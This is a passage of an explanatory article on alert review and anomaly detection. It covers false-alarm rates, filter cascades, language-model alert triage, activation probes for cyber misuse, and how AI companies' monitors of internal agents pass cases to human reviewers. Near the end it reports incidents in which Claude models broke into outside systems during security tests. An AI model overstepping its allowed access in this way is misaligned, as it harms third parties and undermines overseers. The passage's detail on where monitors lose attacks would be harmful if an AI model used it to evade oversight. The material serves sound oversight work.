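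The burden of false alarms depends on whether each hospital stay or each prediction counts as one case. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the second version of the model had an AUROC of 0.86 and a precision of 14.5% when each stay counted once. The model scores each patient repeatedly during a stay, and when each prediction counted separately, the AUROC was 0.62 and the precision about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one. A hospital that shows clinicians every alert gets the per-prediction results. Silencing repeated alerts for the same patient, as the multicentre validation recommends, brings the results closer to the per-stay figures but risks hiding a real deterioration after an early false alarm.

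### Rare targets and unreliable alarms

The cost rule treats the reviewers' catch rate r as fixed, but experiments suggest that it falls when real targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

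Reviewers see only flagged cases, so the prevalence they face is the precision of the list. In the running example, precision is 0.9%, which is close to the hardest condition in the experiment.

Later work disputed the cause. Fleck and Mitroff showed in 2007 that most of the extra misses disappeared when volunteers could correct their last answer, which suggested that people had been pressing "no" too fast out of habit. Wolfe and colleagues then found that the effect persisted in harder searches even when corrections were allowed. They attributed much of it to people demanding stronger evidence before reporting a target when they rarely see one. Short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback partly restored people's willingness to say "yes".

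Like laboratory volunteers, who have little training and nothing at stake, radiologists miss more targets when targets are rare. In a 2013 study, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer to the normal workload of a US hospital over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, compared with 12% when radiologists read the same images in an experiment where half showed cancer. Experts may be worse off than volunteers in one respect, because an analyst who closes a real attack as harmless may never learn of the mistake.

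Security alerts differ from pictures because an analyst can look up more information. *Cry Wolf* (Roden, 2020) describes an experiment in which people judged alerts about "impossible travel", where one account logs in from two places too far apart for anyone to have travelled between them in the time between logins. In a fuller report, Layman and Roden (2023) compared a group whose alerts were 50% false with a group whose alerts were 86% false. The 86% group took 40% longer and had 47% lower precision, but it did not miss significantly more real attacks.

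Much of the drop in precision could come from the smaller share of real alerts, not from a change in how reviewers behaved. Reviewers who accept 80% of real alerts and 20% of false ones in both conditions would have a precision of 80% in the first and 39% in the second. The absence of extra misses is more informative, but even in the harder condition 14% of alerts were real, far more than in most SOCs, so the experiment doesn't show how reviewers would perform if only 1% were real.

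People also respond less often to alarms they have learned to distrust. In a 1995 experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, about nine in ten participants roughly matched their response rate to the alarm's reliability. If a quarter of the alarms were real, they responded to about a quarter of them. A reviewer who did this with the running example would open nine flags a day. If the reviewer picked those flags at random, they would include a real anomaly about once every 12 days.

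Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses in a children's hospital and reported in 2015 that the nurses responded to alarms more slowly when they had heard more unnecessary alarms in the previous two hours. But the nurses may have been busier at those times, or may have correctly judged that the alarm could wait.

If reviewers catch a smaller share of anomalies when precision is lower, lowering the threshold can reduce the number they find. Suppose they catch 80% of the anomalies in the list of 289 flags but only 70% in the list of 1,009. They would find 6.6 anomalies a day from the shorter list and 6.3 from the longer one, even though the longer list contains more. Nobody has measured these catch rates for such a monitor, so its users would have to measure them by mixing known anomalies into the list and counting how many the reviewers recognise.

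### When false alarms are worth having

Some false alarms are useful. An alert about outdated Java identifies a weakness that an attacker could exploit later, and an alert about a failed attack shows which machines someone is trying to break into. A team that counts both as waste will overestimate how much of its reviewers' effort is wasted.

A more serious argument for tolerating false alarms is that some misses are catastrophic. If an anomaly would cost $10 million instead of $10,000, the threshold in the cost rule falls from 0.25% to 0.00025%. That is below the base rate of one in 100,000, so under the rule people would review all million cases every day, flagged or not. The reviews would cost $20 million a day and prevent an expected $80 million in losses.

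The calculation is correct if its assumptions hold, but it requires over 20,000 reviewers who still catch 80% of anomalies when only one case in 100,000 is anomalous. In practice, a team runs out of staff and attention long before it reaches the limit set by the cost rule. A team that fears a catastrophic miss may gain more by having a second person review the top 50 cases than by reviewing the next 50.

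The same reasoning applies to a bedside monitor. A nurse can check on a patient in seconds and a missed cardiac arrest can kill, so any single alarm is worth answering even if it has an 89% chance of being false. With 187 alarms per bed per day, each unnecessary alarm also makes staff slightly less likely to answer the next one.

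## Can flagged cases be filtered before a person sees them?

Reviewers' time usually runs out long before computing time does, so many organisations put a second automatic check between the detector and the reviewers. In this arrangement, called a cascade, a detector that needs little computation screens every case, a more intensive one rechecks the cases the first one flags, and people review what remains. Because the second stage handles so few cases, it can read a full login history or look up who owns a machine.

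### The arithmetic of a cascade

An anomaly reaches a person only if both stages flag it, so a filter placed after a detector can lose anomalies but can't recover any the detector missed. If the first stage flags a share d₁ of anomalies and the second keeps a share d₂ of those, the cascade's detection rate is d₁ × d₂. If each stage keeps 90% of the anomalies it receives, two stages pass on 81% and three pass on about 73%.

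False alarms shrink in the same way. If the first stage flags a share f₁ of normal cases and the second keeps a share f₂ of those false alarms, the overall false-alarm rate is f₁ × f₂. But f₂ is hard to know. Engineers usually measure the second detector's false-alarm rate on ordinary normal cases, but the only normal cases it receives in the cascade are those the first detector wrongly flagged. The measured rate equals f₂ only if the two stages err independently.

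In the running example, the first stage passes on 9 anomalies and 1,000 false alarms a day. Suppose the second stage keeps 90% of the anomalies and flags 1% of ordinary normal cases. If the two stages' errors are independent, people would see 8.1 anomalies and 10 false alarms a day, a precision of 45%. If the same unusual but normal cases tend to trigger both stages, and the second keeps half of the false alarms, people would see 500 of them and precision would be 1.6%. For example, any two stages that both search for database commands would flag sales of the "drop table" furniture. A second stage that takes into account what the customer sells would not make the same mistake.

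Shared errors harm detection less. When one stage easily detects an anomaly, the other often does too, so the share of anomalies that both stages catch may be higher than the product of their separate detection rates.

A second stage also allows the first to be less strict. If scores follow the bell curves assumed earlier, lowering the first threshold until it flags 1% of normal cases raises the first stage's detection rate from 90% to 98%. The second stage then rechecks about 10,000 cases and, if the two stages' errors are independent, passes on 8.8 anomalies and 100 false alarms. A single detector strict enough to raise only 100 false alarms would catch 7.4 anomalies.

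### Language models that close alerts

Security teams increasingly use language models as the second stage. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested this on a simulated network modelled on Google's published infrastructure. Over a day and a half, the first stage combined weak signals into 114 alerts, 49 of them false. The alerts covered 39 of the 73 simulated attacks. A language model then read each alert with some of the events behind it and could close the alert as harmless.

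| Second stage | False alarms a day | Attack alerts closed | Detected attacks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.7 | 31 of 59 | 17 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 21 of 59 | 12 of 39 |
| Flash-Lite with limits on closing | 7.3 | 17 of 59 | 11 of 39 |

The models removed about 90% of the false alarms, but they also closed a third to a half of the scored alerts in which an attack was visible. The last column is lower because an attack is lost only when all of its alerts are closed. In the last row, the model could close an alert only if it was at least 90% confident and the first stage had not rated the risk very high. This rule saved six of the 17 lost attacks but let through 4.6 more false alarms a day.

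With the costs assumed for the running example, this filter would lose far more money than it saved. Gemini 4 removed 44 false alarms, which saved $880 in review costs at $20 each. But it also removed 12 attacks, and reviewing those would have prevented an expected $96,000 in losses. Filtering had little to offer because more than half of the alerts were real.

Filtering can help more when nearly all flags are false, but a stricter threshold is then an alternative. If Gemini 4 performed equally well on the 1,009 flags in the running example, people would see about 6.2 anomalies and 100 false alarms. With a stricter threshold and no filter, the detector could deliver 7.4 anomalies with the same number of false alarms. This comparison depends on the bell curves, and the filter would be more useful if the detector ranked cases poorly.

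Computing cost is a minor concern. Gemini 4 cost about 1.2 cents per alert, so it could recheck 1,009 flags for about $12. Reading all one million cases would cost about $12,000 a day.

### Second opinions that are not independent

Results depend on how the model investigates as well as on which model is used. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, had language models search logs to investigate 1,247 alerts from four days of recorded network activity. Five common ways of organising the investigation missed between 40% and 70% of the 225 attack alerts. Many of the misses came after the model searched for related activity and found nothing. In those cases, four of the five approaches closed at least 88% of the attack alerts, although the model might have searched for the wrong thing.

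Asking a model to check its own work made the results worse. When the model reviewed and revised its answers, it corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong. When it wrote questions to check its own work, it corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. The model did the review in the same context as its original reasoning, and often reinterpreted the old evidence instead of finding more.

Tsegai and colleagues then split the work among three model instances. The first proposes a decision, the second challenges it from a separate context, and the third judges between them, requiring stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. The judge corrected 31 wrong proposals and reversed no correct ones. The system missed 3.1% of attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to people. About one in 20 of the alerts it sent was a false alarm.

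The test was easier than it appears from those figures. Two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the normal ones. Anyone who escalated every alert from those two rules and closed the rest would have missed 2.2% of attack alerts and raised no false alarms. Choosing those rules requires knowing the answers, as did choosing the single lines of code that Wu and Keogh used on Yahoo's benchmark. Still, the test is weak evidence about attacks that resemble normal work, which is where Canale's models failed.

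### Activation probes as a cheap first stage

A company that runs a chatbot can screen conversations with a second language model, but doing this for every conversation can double the cost of the service. A cheaper first stage is an activation probe, a small classifier that takes as input the activations the chatbot has already computed. Unlike the unsupervised detectors described earlier, it is trained on conversations labelled harmful or harmless.

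In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on attacks in inputs of up to about a million tokens (the word fragments a language model reads).

| Probe | Long attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
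| Attention (learned weights for tokens) | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest-scoring window of ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The averaging probe failed because a long input dilutes the evidence. If a harmful request takes up 100 of 900,000 tokens and each of those 100 scores 10 points above normal, the average rises by about 0.001 points. Using only the highest-scoring tokens avoids dilution but brings back the problem of repeated looks, because a few of 900,000 harmless tokens will score high by chance.

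As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest result. One odd token is therefore usually not enough to trigger a flag, but a short request still stands out. Training the attention probe on long inputs worked about as well but took 22 times as much compute.

The repair solved the length problem but little else. The selected probe still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. It also flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, which would be 7,000 false alarms per million such prompts.

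Kramár and colleagues gave the probe two thresholds. It passes prompts that score below the lower one, flags those above the upper one, and sends the doubtful ones in between to a language model. This can catch anomalies that the probe alone would miss, because the language model also checks prompts that score slightly too low for a single threshold to flag. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide.

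A newer probe does better than some language models at the task it was trained for, detecting cyber misuse. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*) trained a probe that updates a running memory at each token, using over a million labelled passages from long sessions with AI agents. It detected 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a language model that read the text. They set both monitors' thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a separate set of difficult examples.

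The comparison gives the probe an advantage because the same language model labelled both the training and the test data, answering many questions about each passage. The probe therefore had a million examples of that model's decisions, while Kimi K3 had a written policy and one attempt per passage. On single requests outside a longer session, the three language models tested did better than the probe at low false-alarm rates.

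They also raised fewer false alarms. Among 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, the probe flagged 18 and Kimi K3 flagged one. If Kimi K3 rechecked the probe's flags at the same settings, only cases flagged by both would remain. That would leave at most one false alarm, whether or not the two err independently, and at most 72.7% of the harmful passages.

Running the probe slightly reduces the model's output. With 64 simultaneous users, output fell by 0.6% when the probe ran on a fifth graphics processor, beside the four that served the model, and by 4.8% when it ran on one of those four.

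### What AI companies send to human reviewers

AI companies also monitor the agents their own staff use. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that its monitor for internal coding agents had examined tens of millions of trajectories (full records of an agent's work on a task). About 1,000 moderate alerts went to people, or at most one for every 10,000 trajectories. If each alert took ten minutes to review, one person would need about 21 working days to review them all.

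OpenAI used GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of its most powerful models at the time, as the first stage. It read 99.9% of internal coding traffic, including the agents' reasoning, and the more severe cases reached a person within 30 minutes. OpenAI also describes a later system for long-running agents, in which the monitor can pause a session and prompt the user to take a closer look. The user can let the agent continue if the alarm was false. This leaves the decision to the person who knows best what the agent was supposed to do, but who also wants the work finished.

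Anthropic reviews its internal agents' work after the fact, and according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it has extended this monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. A second-stage filter leaves about 50 trajectories a week for manual review, according to the blog ai.rud.is (2026) in its reading of the company's August 2026 risk report, and one person could read that many in a day.

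Such small numbers could mean that there are few genuine cases to find, or that the filters discard many of them. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* argues that the published figures are not enough to tell which. Both companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are records written to contain the kind of harmful action the companies fear. Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag these records, but not how often the records pass the later filters and reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged everything its employees had independently reported, but this is weak evidence of the monitor's reliability if employees notice only obvious cases.

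Without figures for the later stages, a monitor's detection rate can greatly overstate how many attacks the whole pipeline catches. If a monitor flags 95% of synthetic attacks, a second filter keeps 60% of those and reviewers recognise 80% of the attacks they see, the pipeline catches only 46%. GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of synthetic attacks that reach reviewers and the share of those that reviewers escalate. It also asks for the share of the agents' output that the company monitors and the time between an attack and its detection.

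### Making each review quicker

Some tools leave the decision to people but try to reduce their work. The simplest tools group related alerts. The compromised database server at the supercomputing centre set off about 1,100 alerts. Reviewing them one by one, at ten minutes each, would take 183 hours, but an analyst could treat them as a single incident.

Alerts that don't share a machine or account can still have been flagged for similar reasons. Gangler, Ishida and colleagues (2025), in *Signatures to help interpretability of anomalies*, used this similarity to sort through spectra of exploding stars. Each spectrum records a star's brightness at 289 wavelengths, along with the uncertainty of each measurement. Their detector, an isolation forest, repeatedly splits the data at random and gives a high anomaly score to cases that end up alone after few splits. A case's "signature" shows how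 much the splits on each measurement helped to isolate it.

The signature of the most anomalous spectrum was dominated by the uncertainties, not the brightness, so the detector had found a poor measurement. Many of the others were probably poor measurements too. Gangler and colleagues sorted the 232 most anomalous spectra into five groups with similar signatures, and four of the groups had the signature typical of noise. That left 39 spectra for an astronomer to inspect, a sixth of the total. They measured the reduction in work but not the number of discoveries. The 193 spectra set aside could include an interesting star observed on a bad night.

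Feature explanations can also help an analyst review a single case. In *Sequential Feature Explanations for Anomaly Detection*, Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues (2015) point out that even after a detector flags an anomaly, the analyst may miss it because the relevant detail is one among thousands. They propose revealing the case's features one at a time until the analyst can decide. One version starts with the feature whose value is least probable, then adds whichever feature makes the combination least probable. A bank's analyst might first see that a payment was made at 4 a.m., and then that it went to a country where the customer had never sent money.

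This helps only if the detector flagged the case for a relevant reason. Siddiqui and colleagues also expected it to speed up recognizing anomalies more than clearing normal cases, because the features that explain a harmless payment may come late in the list or be missing from the data. Where 99% of flags are false, most of the reviewers' work is clearing normal cases.

### Learning from reviewers' verdicts

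Each closed or escalated case is also evidence of what the monitor's users care about. In *REFINE*, Chen, Long and Wang (2026) used analysts' past verdicts at a large company to write instructions for a language model. For each of four types of alert, the system revised the instructions using 100 old alerts until the model missed none of the threats among them. Of the versions that missed no threats, it kept the one that closed the most false alarms. If every version missed a threat, all alerts of that type would go to a person. Chen and colleagues then tested the instructions on 150 later alerts of each type.

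| Alert type | Threats in the test | Threats escalated | False alarms closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 66 | 100% | 34% |
| Suspicious programs | 60 | 81% | 76% |
| Stolen password data | 19 | 100% | 47% |
| Contact with attackers' servers | 5 | 100% | 98% |

The model in the second row had a perfect record on old alerts but not on later ones. The last row's result looks best, but it is based on only five threats, and a model that misses 40% of such threats would still catch all five about 8% of the time. The phishing result is the most reliable, but the model in that test closed only a third of the false alarms.

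The test also used the analysts' verdicts as the correct answers. In the study by Moosmann and colleagues, analysts recognised 79% of real threats. A model trained on verdicts like theirs will learn to close some real attacks, and a test based on the same verdicts will count those closures as correct.

### Auditing what nobody reviewed

When a filter closes a case, nobody learns whether it was right. The team can calculate the precision of the cases it reviews, but the misses are all among the cases it doesn't. Feedback from reviewers cannot fill the gap, because they give verdicts only on what reaches them. The remedy is to review a random sample of the closed cases too. If people check n of M closed cases and find k anomalies, the estimated number of missed anomalies is

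k × M / n.

If the reviewers recognise only a share r of the anomalies they see, the estimate must be divided by r. The sample must be random, because staff who pick the most suspicious closed cases will find more anomalies but won't know how many the rest contain.

Suppose a filter as good as Canale's Gemini 4 closes 903 of the 1,009 daily flags, including 2.8 anomalies. Checking 30 closed cases a day takes five hours and should turn up about three anomalies in a month, if reviewers recognise them all. Because three is such a small count, the total missed that month could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 260, but even 20 would mean that the filter loses real cases. In the system by Chen and colleagues, a single missed threat in such a sample makes the model relearn its instructions.

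Misses by the first stage are much harder to find. In the running example, one anomaly a day is among the 999,000 unflagged cases, and a random sample of 1,000 has a 0.1% chance of including it. If the sample contains no anomalies, the team can be 95% confident only that there are fewer than about 3,000 in the rest. The sample could reveal a common kind of anomaly that the detector fails to flag, but it cannot show that misses are rare.

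A team can learn more from the same number of checks by sampling some groups more heavily, such as cases just below the threshold, and weighting the results. An anomaly found in a group where people check one case in 30 counts as 30, and one found where they check one in 1,000 counts as 1,000. Every group needs some chance of selection, or its anomalies will never be counted.

The sample also has to come from everything the system did, including cases that never reached the monitor. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. It found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. The search that selected those transcripts missed some, including one that contained a fourth incident, so an audit of only the 141,000 could not have found it.

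Anthropic then ran a two-stage search of about 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) to Claude for review. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Random sampling would be a poor check on this search because the four incidents consisted of only seven test runs, so even a sample of a million transcripts would have only about a 1.4% chance of including any of them. Synthetic cases planted at the start of the pipeline are a more practical check, but they cover only the kinds of incident someone thought to imitate.
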